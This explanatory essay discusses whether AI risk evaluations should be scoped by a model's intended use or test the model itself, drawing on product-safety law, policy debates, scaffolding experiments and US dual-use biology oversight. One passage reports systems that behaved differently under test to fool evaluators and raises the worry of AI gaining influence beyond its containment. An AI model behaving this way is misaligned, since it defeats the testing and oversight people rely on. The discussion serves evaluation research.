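# Intended use as a guide to which AI model risks to test

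## What it means to scope an evaluation by intended use

An AI evaluation is a set of tests of a model, or of a product built around one, to find out what it can do and what could go wrong. Evaluators cannot test for everything, so they often scope an evaluation by intended use, which means asking what the model is for, where it will run and who will use it, and then testing the risks those answers suggest.

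Suppose a retailer buys a language model, sold as a customer-service assistant, to answer questions about refunds and deliveries. Its testers check whether the assistant gives wrong answers, is rude, or leaks other customers' data. Because they test only for this use, they do not check what the model could do if somebody trained it further on different material or connected it to a terminal, where it could run commands on a computer.

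The retailer's list is close to official advice. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covers five risks: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to prompts that try to override an app's safety mechanisms. The tester lists the common usage scenarios, asks which of the five risks apply to each, and then asks whether a failure would matter enough, legally or for someone's safety, to justify testing. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patient histories and gives triage advice. Inaccuracy is a concern for both tasks, and bias is a concern for triage because the chatbot might systematically recommend less care for some groups. Data leakage and hostile prompts are lower priorities because the app is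 assumed to have only internal users, though IMDA still advises a small, simple test for risks of this sort.

For a customer-service app, IMDA recommends checking that it accurately answers questions covered by the company's own documents and declines all others. For example, the app should explain the policy when asked about a refund for a television, but say it cannot help when asked whether parents should be held responsible for their children's crimes. That refusal shows how the app behaves with its instructions and filters in place, but it is poor evidence of what the underlying model could do without them.

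### Models, products and the tests that fit them

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collects 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" from academic papers and from regulatory and policy documents, and finds that the boundary between the two is often unclear. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure of the calculations that use them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. The deployer's standing instructions and any document search belong to the system. Put simply, a system is a product built on a model, and one model can be used in many products.

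Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system because components around the model had led the model to produce the material.

A model's deployment context is the setting in which it runs: its users, task, tools, safeguards and any human oversight. Intended use is what the developer or deployer says the model or product is for, including the expected users and setting. Two parties can state different intended uses for the same model. The company that trained the retailer's model may call it a general assistant, while the retailer calls it a refund desk. Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that a developer could reasonably have predicted, such as a customer asking the refund desk about a drug interaction. Off-label use, a related term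 from medicine, is the use of an approved or released product for a purpose, group or setting that nobody approved, tested or meant it for.

A use-scoped evaluation tests only the risks expected under the intended use. A model-level evaluation tests what the model can do or tends to do, whatever product it ends up in. Model-level work depends heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the most a model can do. A single refusal, for example, does not show that a model is incapable of the task.

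Elicitation often uses techniques that outsiders might use. One is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data or rewards. Another is scaffolding, the software around a model, such as tools, memory and control loops, that lets it act in several steps. The terminal in the retailer's case would be scaffolding. Almost anybody can use both techniques on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

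### Where the practice comes from

Product safety law commonly starts from a product's stated purpose, which makes good sense in that setting. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground. In the EU, a manufacturer follows one standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams, even when the material is identical. Purpose also determines whether a product is good enough. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony sold for competitions because it was two centimetres over their height limit. The EU's AI Act later adopted the same idea.

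Medical-device rules make the stated purpose more formal. In the US federal regulations, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines the phrase as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a device's label, and eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* requires directions that let a layperson use the device safely for its intended purposes. Johner Institute's *intended purpose* quotes the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical-device risk, under which intended use typically includes the medical indication, patient population, part of the body, user profile, environment and operating principle. "Customer-service assistant" is a much less detailed description, since it omits how much the customers know, what the assistant can access and who checks its answers.

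Product safety assessments also cover uses beyond the stated purpose. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines intended use as use in line with the information supplied with a product or, where there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The assessor first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards at each stage from installation to disposal. The assessor reduces any risk that is not tolerable. ISS's *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, an entry in the Serbian standards institute's glossary, notes that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional, and that professionals commit it as well as lay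 users.

An AI tester who considers only the stated purpose is therefore using half of the product-safety method, which also covers "readily predictable" uses. Considering both would help, but it would still be hard to decide which uses of an AI model are readily predictable. Everyone knows that small children put toys in their mouths, but people have no comparable experience with a product that can attempt most tasks a person can describe.

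In safety engineering, a tradition that dates from around 1950, engineers fix the operating conditions before they begin their analysis. For a self-driving car, these conditions are called the operational design domain and include the road layouts, speed limits and weather in which the car is supposed to drive. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a reliable way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. In a safety case, the structured argument submitted to a regulator, engineers claim only that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment.

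Some car-industry standards allow engineers to analyse a component apart from any particular vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is hard in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that might be fitted at each wheel, on the rear axle and at each front wheel, or at the rear only. Although the motor had only a handful of possible positions, covering all the arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design.

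*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in 2019, gave machine learning its own version of the stated purpose. It proposed that a one- or two-page record, called a model card, accompany each released model. The card's "Intended Use" section has fields for primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses, the last inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry warns against using the model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and another directs people with colour photographs to a different classifier. The section was also meant to shape the testing. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, and choosing those groups required considering the model's intended use and likely context.

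The out-of-scope field has since expanded to cover misuse and risk assessment. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) categorized what developers write in their documentation, and its tally was 87 for out-of-scope uses and 82 for malicious use and misuse. The documentation for Falcon-180B, a large open model, lists production use without adequate risk assessment as out of scope, which in effect leaves the assessment to whoever downloads the model. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) asks for potential misuse in the same field where Mitchell and colleagues had listed short texts and colour photographs.

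Documenting a misuse does little to prevent it. ISO and IEC rank information for users last among ways to reduce risk, after safe design and protective devices, because users might not follow it.

### Why it worked, and what general-purpose models change

Scoping an evaluation by intended use was sound practice for most of the systems that model cards first described. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A task-specific system learns from examples paired with correct answers, such as photographs labelled by whether the person is smiling. The developer sets some examples aside before training and afterwards counts how often the system gets them right. The target of the test is obvious because it is the task in the training data. The tester knows what kinds of input the system will receive and can cover them reasonably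 well. A second tester with the same data and measure can reproduce the result.

It also helped that developer and customer often built such a system together, so both knew its final use, and that moving to a new task usually meant building a new model. The stated purpose still did not guarantee how a model would be used, and Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards partly because people were using models in settings that did not suit them. But the smile detector's purpose was close to a technical description of the system, so a tester who relied on it would not miss an unrelated capability such as writing software.

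A general-purpose model is one that its developer trained without a specific task in mind and that others can adapt to many. A language model of this kind learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of text, and the internal representations it builds are also useful for translation, programming, legal drafting and much else. Its developer can fill in the intended-use field only with something so broad that it excludes almost nothing. Boine and Rolnick point out that GPT-3, a leading language model with no intended purpose, came out in June 2020, about ten months before the first draft of an AI Act that relied heavily on intended purposes.

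Adapting a model is also far easier than it used to be. According to Wang and colleagues, people can fine-tune a general-purpose model without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer may not know they are doing it or why.

Model-level evaluation is hard to scope by intended use because there is no specific task to test. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, but Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". The same model can also behave very differently under different prompts and adaptations. Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally look to applications and consequences rather than to the model, though this remains disputed. Testing without intended use as a guide broadens coverage, but the results are harder to interpret because they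 are no longer tied to a particular use.

### Four ways out of the intended setting

In the simplest case, repurposing, somebody gives the model a task other than the stated one, through new instructions or fine-tuning. Somebody might use a retailer's refund model to screen job applicants or write fraudulent emails, and the retailer's tests would have covered neither.

Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, anyone with a copy can run the model in private, remove its safeguards or retrain it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Terms of use may still apply, but nobody can monitor whether users follow them.

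Scaffolding adds tools, a memory, and a loop that feeds the results of each step back into the model, and it can leave the model's parameters unchanged. A model that could only write out a command can then run it, read the error message and try again.

Finally, the risk can change with the user even when the product and task stay the same. Triage advice poses a different risk when a frightened patient reads it alone than when a nurse checks it. Unintended users also include children and people who mean harm.

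These routes combine easily. A stranger who downloads an open-weight model, retrains it and gives it a terminal has used all four.

### Why evaluators scope anyway

Evaluators don't have the time or money to test every possible use. IMDA acknowledges that most organisations have limited resources. It recommends that those that cannot run a full set of tests run a suitable subset, and that those that cannot repeat everything repeat the prompts that came close to producing unsafe output. Model-level evaluators also have to choose, and they tend to do so by how bad the outcome would be. For example, an early Google DeepMind framework described by McDermid and colleagues concentrated on autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the acceleration of AI research.

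The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) draws on a Singapore programme in which companies tested real applications. It observed that most testing had focused on models and called for a shift towards testing the complete applications people use. A hospital, for example, may tolerate very little fabrication in an app's answers, and a general test of the underlying model will not establish whether the app meets that standard.

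In practice the two kinds of testing depend on each other. IMDA advises app testers to consider the tests that the model's developer has already run, and warns that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Under that division of labour, the retailer can reasonably test only refunds, manners and data leaks and leave the terminal to the developer, provided the developer has tested it on the version of the model that the retailer is running.

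## The argument over whether risk belongs to the model or to its use

If the retailer leaves testing of the terminal to the model's developer, it relies on the developer to find risks without knowing which product will use the model. Several writers on AI policy doubt that anyone can do this well. They argue that harm comes from a particular use, so a tester who does not know the use has nothing definite to look for. Others reply that some dangers are present however the model is used, and that a tester who waits to learn the intended use may look too late or in the wrong place.

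### The case for context

The best-known argument that risk depends on context is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click on something, as plenty of honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. To make the model refuse every phishing email, a developer would therefore have to make it refuse to write legitimate emails too.

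Those who argue that risk belongs to a model's use say much the same about biology. Someone trying to make a bioweapon has to obtain materials, keep cultures alive and avoid infection, and most of the questions they would ask concern synthetic biology in general. To be sure of never helping, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading framing afterwards, and a student's homework question looks like anyone else's.

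Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they break an attack on a company's employee into steps: scanning social media profiles, picking targets, writing the messages, and exploiting accounts with stolen passwords. They say none of these tasks is inherently malicious, which is hard to accept for the last one. But their broader point still holds, because the plan that joins the steps is in the attacker's own software, outside the model. A developer could give the model far more information about each user so it could judge intent, but that would expose personal data and create new openings for attack.

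Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their argument. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train models to refuse requests for them. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, then withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person in the picture consented. They still think refusing all nudes is worthwhile, because society loses much less from that than from a ban on writing emails. They also say their argument is weaker for accidents and bias than for misuse, and that studying models makes sense when the worry is people relying on bad legal or medical advice.

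The essay mainly argues that defences belong mostly outside the model, in places such as email scanners and lists of harmful websites. It gives little support to testing only the intended use. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, since the answer is always yes. They want red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to discover how much attackers can now do. For example, a red team could test whether a model can automate a whole cyberattack, from gathering information to hiding the traces. The team may need to build the best attack software it can around the model, which no developer lists as an intended use. Narayanan and Kapoor would give this job to outsiders, because a developer who built such software might have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that helps hackers. "Context" in this argument therefore includes the attacker's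 context, which intended use leaves out.

Wang and colleagues prefer to regulate applications for similar reasons, and would base the scrutiny each one gets on "the deployment context and intended use". A general-purpose model that writes children's stories raises questions about suitable content, one that drafts contracts raises questions about client confidentiality, and one that writes software may introduce security holes. These uses share little beyond technical facts about the model, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. Those facts are easy for regulators to measure but are poor guides to harm, so rules aimed at the model end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Companies can also avoid such rules, as seed producers did when European law singled out crops altered with recombinant DNA. They switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation,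 which may be as risky or riskier.

Wang and colleagues also allow large exceptions. They accept rules tied to the technology if rules about uses are impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. Their main candidate is catastrophic misuse, such as help with a bioweapon, because a penalty after the event would come too late. For biological weapons, they also suggest tracing a "risk chain" from a person's intention through a pathogen's genome to a live culture and its release, and asking at each link whether AI removes an obstacle that existing rules depend on. This analysis starts from a person with bad intentions, so it covers uses that a product's stated purpose would exclude.

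### What a test of the model alone can identify

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give the argument a mathematical form. They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's trained parameters, S is the scaffolding and C is the deployment context. They count the prompt, memory, document search, user interface and tools as scaffolding, and the users, the task and the oversight as context. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that act through tools, uses a very similar division into model, control software and environment.

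Suppose two clinics use the same model, M, to answer questions about medicines. The first clinic's software passes each question to the model and displays the first reply. The second clinic's software makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks whether two drugs interact, the first product answers, while the second asks for the missing facts. Any test of M alone must give the same result for both clinics, even though their products behave differently. Such a test therefore cannot identify B, in the statistical sense, unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

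The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how much S and C matter in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. They first audited ten well-known benchmarks, plus one that tests AI models as judges of other models' answers. Two outside raters scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on whether it measured eight features of real interaction, such as asking for clarification, remembering what a user said earlier, or working under a company's policies. The raters agreed on 81 of 88 scores. None of the eleven benchmarks measured whether a model helps its user check an answer, for instance by stating its assumptions or its uncertainty. Only one measured whether a model lets its user steer how it works, and it did so only partly, scoring 1.

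Using data from real conversations did not fix this. One of the benchmarks, WildBench, draws on more than a million chatbot conversations but scores a single response against a checklist.

The researchers then added five more benchmarks, and again none earned credit for helping users check answers. That result involved a judgement call about HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. One rater had given it a 1 for its explanation measures and the other a 0, and the rule for borderline cases was to take the lower score. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this conservative, and it does limit praise for benchmarks, but it also favours the paper's thesis. The audit gives good reason to distrust claims about a deployed product that rest on a high benchmark score, but it covers helpfulness and alignment benchmarks, so it has little bearing on tests for dangerous abilities.

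Their second piece of evidence is an experiment. They put 15 medical, legal and technical questions to three models under four different sets of standing instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. The raters scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions lay behind each one. Twelve of the questions left out information that a careful adviser would want. For those twelve, the average scores for helping the user check the answer, out of 2, were:

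| Standing instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Clarify the request first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user check the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's. Llama scored highest with no instructions, though the differences between its scores could be chance. Vishwarupe and colleagues take the results as direct evidence that the effect of scaffolding depends on the model, which seems right. But the GPT-4o results also support the view that risk belongs to the model. A tester who had seen only the plain version of GPT-4o would have correctly predicted its average score under all three other sets of instructions. Likewise, Llama did not let the user steer its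 method in any of its 60 transcripts. On this evidence, only some behaviour belongs to the model for practical purposes.

The experiment was small, with each figure in the table based on twelve questions, and it varied only the instructions. It included no tools, memory or real users, so it provides some evidence about S and almost none about C.

The paper's rule for interpreting evidence is that a result at one level supports claims at that level and gives "only an upper bound" for claims about anything closer to deployment. If this means that a product can do no better than the plain model, Claude's jump from 0.42 to 2.00 contradicts it. The same mistake would be more serious with a dangerous ability, since a tester might take the plain model's low score as the most anyone could get out of it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) lists three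 ways people can make a system more capable without improving the base model: giving it more computing power while it runs, adding scaffolds and similar enhancements, and supplying restricted assets.

### Replies from the other side

Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor within about two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes at the system or its deployment, and that "blanket statements excluding one or the other are not helpful". Narayanan and Kapoor come close to conceding this in the exceptions they allow.

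Whether a risk belongs to the model or to its use depends partly on whether anyone downstream can act on it. A retailer can test the model it uses to handle refunds, and a clinic can test the one it uses to give advice on medicines. But a criminal who downloads an open-weight model is its deployer, and he won't test it for safety. The developer is then the last cooperative party to handle the model before it causes harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related legal point that many cases of wrongdoing are easier to address through the developer than through the deployer.

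Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to the whole sequence in which a company builds a product, tests it, and then releases it or sends it back for more work. That sequence suits products whose harm happens mostly after release, such as a car with a faulty brake line, which endangers nobody until it is on a public road. Korzekwa thinks advanced AI could do serious damage while its developer is still building and testing it, by gaining influence outside the computers meant to contain it. An evaluation limited to customers and their tasks would begin after that danger had arisen.

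His other objection is that a finished system's behaviour under test may not predict its behaviour later. In one of his examples, a researcher simulating the evolution of digital organisms tried to remove any mutation that made them reproduce faster, by measuring each mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminating the fast ones. Reproduction rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop reproducing there. In another, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human judges as though it was grasping it.

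These are small systems, and they don't show how often a large language model would do something similar. They count against model-level tests as much as use-scoped ones, since a model that behaves differently when tested can mislead either kind of tester. Only Korzekwa's point about timing bears directly on intended use, because a company can take risks with a model long before deciding what to sell. He accepts that rules like those for product safety may still be part of a wider approach.

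McDermid and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, largely tie risk to the context of use, but they see a place for both "downstream" and "upstream" safety work. Downstream work, the safety engineer's approach, starts with a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and works back to the faults that could cause it. Upstream work, which developers of general-purpose models practise, starts with what the model can do. In the downstream view, a capability is not yet a hazard, because a model that can gather resources and run more copies of itself might use them to attack something, to look for biological markers of cancer, or to draw cats.

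Even so, engineers have a category, "particular risks", for dangers that are hard to analyse one part at a time. For example, when an aircraft engine bursts, its fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the dangerous capabilities on AI developers' lists are best thought of in the same way.

McDermid and colleagues also raise the problem of common failures, which is a reason to test the model itself even when everyone uses a product as intended. Two products that share a model may fail in the same way at the same time. They imagine the booking systems for every form of transport failing together. A maritime regulator lacks both the legal power and the staff to look beyond shipping, so McDermid and colleagues would have sector regulators assess particular products while a national AI regulator handles direct uses of general-purpose models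 and risks that cross sectors. Developers would pass on what they learn from testing about how a model tends to fail. If it performs badly on data unlike its training data, for example, engineers working on a self-driving car could ask whether the change from French to German road signs is large enough to matter.

This division of labour is sensible, though the paper describes the link between the two kinds of analysis as an unsolved research problem. The division also depends on having an engineer downstream, and the paper acknowledges that people can download a language model and use it directly for all sorts of tasks.

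Some of the dispute is about legal duties more than tests. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that both models and uses make poor triggers for regulation, and would place duties on the large companies at the frontier. It argues that rules about uses can burden everyone who adopts AI, while rules about models go out of date. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold. Making the company responsible would avoid that problem, but the company would still have to decide which settings to test.

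### The same argument applies to tests of products

Vishwarupe and colleagues direct their identifiability argument at tests of models, but it applies equally to use-scoped tests. When the retailer tests its refund desk, it learns the value of f for one model, one set of software and one group of customers. Adding a terminal changes S, letting in a fraudster changes C, and fine-tuning the model changes M. The retailer can't use the formula to carry its result over to any of these cases.

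A test of the "bare" model also has a setting, in which S is a plain prompt and C is a tester with a list of questions. Both kinds of evaluation sample a few points from a very large space of possible settings. A use-scoped evaluation samples the settings where the developer or deployer expects the product to be used, while good model-level work looks for the settings in which the model can do the most. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers replace "model M is aligned" with a statement of how M scored under a particular S and C. A retailer that followed this advice would claim only that its assistant was safe for refund questions from ordinary customers, with its current instructions and filters.

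Researchers can measure how far results carry over from one setting to another. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first through plain prompts and then through three kinds of scaffold, and scored 60,112 responses. With two of the scaffolds, average safety scores stayed within two percentage points of the plain result. The third, which splits a task among several calls to the model and combines the answers, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It also removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the models were in effect taking a different test.

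Individual results changed much more than the averages did. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer could not have guessed its model's result from the average, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. His benchmarks cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and needless refusals, so they don't show how well results about dangerous abilities carry over from one configuration to another.

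### Adding up harm across settings

Because no test covers every setting, it helps to ask how much of the total harm lies in the settings a test leaves out. A simple sum gives the structure:

expected harm = Σ (probability of a setting × harm in that setting)

The sum runs over every setting in which the model might operate. "Harm" here should mean only the harm that the model adds to what people could do without it, known as its marginal risk. An evaluation scoped to intended use covers only the terms for the intended settings.

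The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 98% of sessions with a model are intended uses, which do 1 unit of harm per million sessions. The other 2% are unintended and do 200 units per million. Then

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 200 = 0.98 + 4.00 = 4.98 units per million sessions.

Unintended uses account for 4.00 of the 4.98 units of harm, so a test limited to intended uses misses about 80% of the harm even though it covers 98% of the sessions. If unintended uses caused only 5 units of harm per million sessions, the total would fall to 0.98 + 0.10 = 1.08, and the test would miss about 9%. Many evaluators would accept that gap so that they could test the intended uses properly.

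If 2% of sessions are unintended, the test misses more than half of the harm when an unintended session is more than 49 times as harmful as an intended one. The share of unintended sessions matters just as much. If an unintended session still causes 200 units of harm but only 0.1% of sessions are unintended, the test misses about 17% of the harm. People arguing over intended use can therefore think they disagree about what safety is when they actually disagree about how common unintended sessions are and how much harm each one causes.

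Rare disasters are hard to assess with this method. If one session in a million does 5 units of harm, it adds 5 units per million sessions, more than everything in the first example combined. Yet a random sample of 10,000 sessions would have only about a 1% chance of including such a session. The sum also gives an average, so it doesn't show whether harm occurs steadily or all at once because many products share a fault. That difference may matter a great deal to a regulator.

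A large source of unintended harm is not always a reason to test the model. A test is useful if somebody would act differently because of the result. Phishing might account for much of a model's unintended harm, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a developer who confirms that the model can write a persuasive email can't act on the result without making the model refuse honest emails too. The money might do more good if it were spent on spam filters. But if a test showed that a model could run most of a cyberattack unaided, the developer could delay its release or restrict access, and the people defending networks could prepare.

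### A harm that the model-level test misses

A test of the model alone can also misjudge harm in ordinary, intended use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company uses a model to score job applicants out of 100. Two groups of 100 applicants are equally qualified, but scores are spread evenly from 60 to 90 in one group and from 57 to 87 in the other. A model-level test with well-matched applications could find this three-point gap, but how the gap affects applicants depends on how staff use the scores.

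If staff interview everybody who scores at least 60, all 100 applicants in the first group get an interview and about 90 in the second. If they interview only those who score at least 85, about 17 in the first group and 7 in the second get one, so an applicant in the second group has less than half the chance of one in the first. If staff read every application in full and use the score only to settle ties, hardly anybody may miss an interview because of the gap. Staff could also make things worse, for example by overruling low scores only for applicants who remind them of themselves.

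The model is the same throughout, and elicitation, however thorough, would not reveal the cut-off that a personnel department picked. The evaluator has to examine how the company hires. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues more generally that benchmark scores often fail to predict how a deployed system performs, because safety depends on who is using it and why. In this case, intended use is the right place to start, provided that the evaluation includes the staff. A product test that checked only whether the scores were accurate would also miss the harm.

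### What only evidence can settle

Estimating the expected harm from unintended uses requires knowing how likely those uses are and how bad the harm would be, and arguments about the nature of safety can't establish either. A company that hosts its own model can estimate some of the probabilities from its records. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is easier to spot misuse afterwards, across the hundreds of queries an account may have made, than to judge each query as it arrives. Developers have no such records for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

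The two quantities are also linked. Past frequency may be a fair guide to future accidents, but it is less reliable for misuse, because people who want to do harm look for the settings in which a model is most useful to them. The probability of a dangerous setting can therefore rise as soon as people learn that the model is useful there. A developer may find almost no misuse of this year's model only because the model is not yet useful enough to misuse.

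## What dual-use research oversight shows about drawing the scope

Biologists and the officials who fund them have argued over a similar problem for more than twenty years. Dual-use research has a legitimate aim, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. US officials can't closely review every biology project, so they have had to choose among them. At different times they have chosen by a project's purpose, by whether its microbe is on a list, and by what the work might produce. Purpose is the nearest equivalent to an AI model's intended use, and choosing by purpose misses some of the projects that have worried people most.

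### Good intentions and bird flu

Purpose is a natural test for weapons, and the US National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes several rules that use it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing and stockpiling biological weapons but lets them research defences. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 set out, in part, the acceptable reasons for possessing some biological agents. Until the end of 2016, one set of US export controls covered agents modified "for the purpose of increasing their capability to produce casualties".

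Rules based on intent can catch people who mean harm, if investigators can establish that intent. The rules don't cover a well-meaning scientist whose published results would help someone else build a weapon, or whose microbe escapes from the lab.

After somebody posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened the controls on "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins on a government list. Laboratories had to register and researchers had to pass background checks. The programme mainly governs who may hold and ship these agents, and it has no rules about publishing what researchers learn from them.

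*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in 2004, is known as the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the National Research Council committee that wrote it. The committee identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review. It defined them by what they might bring about, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a microbe easier to spread, so an experiment with a good purpose could still need review. In 2005 the government followed the report's advice and created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Two years later the board proposed a narrower category, "dual use research of concern", to emphasize that only a small set of experiments should raise serious worries.

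The board's hardest case came in 2011, when two research teams wanted to publish genetic changes that let H5N1, a bird flu virus, pass between mammals through the air. The teams wanted to understand how a pandemic might start, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded work by researchers in the Netherlands. In December the board unanimously recommended against publication unless the teams removed parts of their methods. It also wanted researchers with a legitimate need to have access to the missing parts, but the government had no power to make anyone withhold them from everyone else. In March 2012, after more discussion and new information, the board recommended publishing revised versions of both papers. The following month, a new charter removed the board's authority to review specific experiments of this sort.

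People could find the results alarming without doubting the researchers' motives. The dispute began after the experiments were over, when the only question left was what to publish. The National Academies later found that intervening before or during research is likely to work better than intervening at publication.

### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, while the dispute was still going on. It applied only to projects that involved at least one of 15 named agents and toxins and included one of seven kinds of experiment, which closely resembled those in the Fink report. For these projects, the researcher assessed the risk and, if necessary, agreed a plan with the funder to reduce it. The funder could refuse or withdraw the money in extreme cases. A second policy, in 2014, required universities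 and other institutions to set up review committees.

This approach used both a list and outcomes, but the list came first. A microbe that was not among the fifteen listed was out of scope, whatever an experiment might do to it.

The National Academies concluded in 2017 that the policy missed biosecurity concerns in several fields, including synthetic biology, genome editing and computational modelling. The policy could also restrict some work with listed agents more than security required. Several experts who spoke to the committee called the policy, in the words of the National Academies, "simultaneously too broad and too narrow". One of their examples was a 2005 paper that modelled the effects of someone putting a toxin into the milk supply. The study involved no laboratory work, and people often do such research outside the institutions that biosafety committees oversee.

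*Microbial threat lists* argues that lists of named microbes may backfire and leave society more vulnerable. The article uses the select agent list as a leading example.

Biologists can now make things that fit no list of organisms. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, discusses engineered systems that range from mixtures of molecules that cannot reproduce to cells with a genome. She argues that oversight should consider a system's intended use together with its properties and deployment context, rather than rely on intended use alone. NIH is also moving away from narrow triggers in its laboratory safety rules. For nearly fifty years, these rules have applied to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards while cutting the paperwork for low-risk work.

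Lists have a large practical advantage because a researcher can find out in a minute whether her microbe is on one. They also let an institution concentrate its training. Between 2004 and 2010, about 10,000 people worked with select agents in the United States. The National Academies' figures for those years show no thefts, one lost shipment out of 3,412, and 11 infections, none of them fatal. Most of the infections happened outside high-containment facilities, in places such as diagnostic laboratories that did not usually handle such dangerous organisms. The list seems to have worked well, though less so where people didn't expect to encounter the listed agents.

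It is harder to say whether the 2012 policy prevented any harm. By 2017 no agency had reported using voluntary redaction to reduce the risk of a project. The journal Nature sought a technical assessment of six worrying papers in 2015 and 2016, and rejected none of them because of risk. These counts are consistent with very little research being dangerous, but also with the policy covering the wrong research.

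### From misuse to accidents

In the summer of 2014 several federal laboratories had serious safety lapses. The government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger properties, and the debate shifted from terrorism towards accidents. This further weakened the case for judging a project by its purpose, because a microbe is just as infectious whether it leaks from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons laboratory.

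The White House issued guidance in January 2017 telling agencies to conduct a review before funding any project that would create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. The health department issued its own rules that December. Klotz and Koblentz, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described those rules as the end of six years of debate over the bird flu work.

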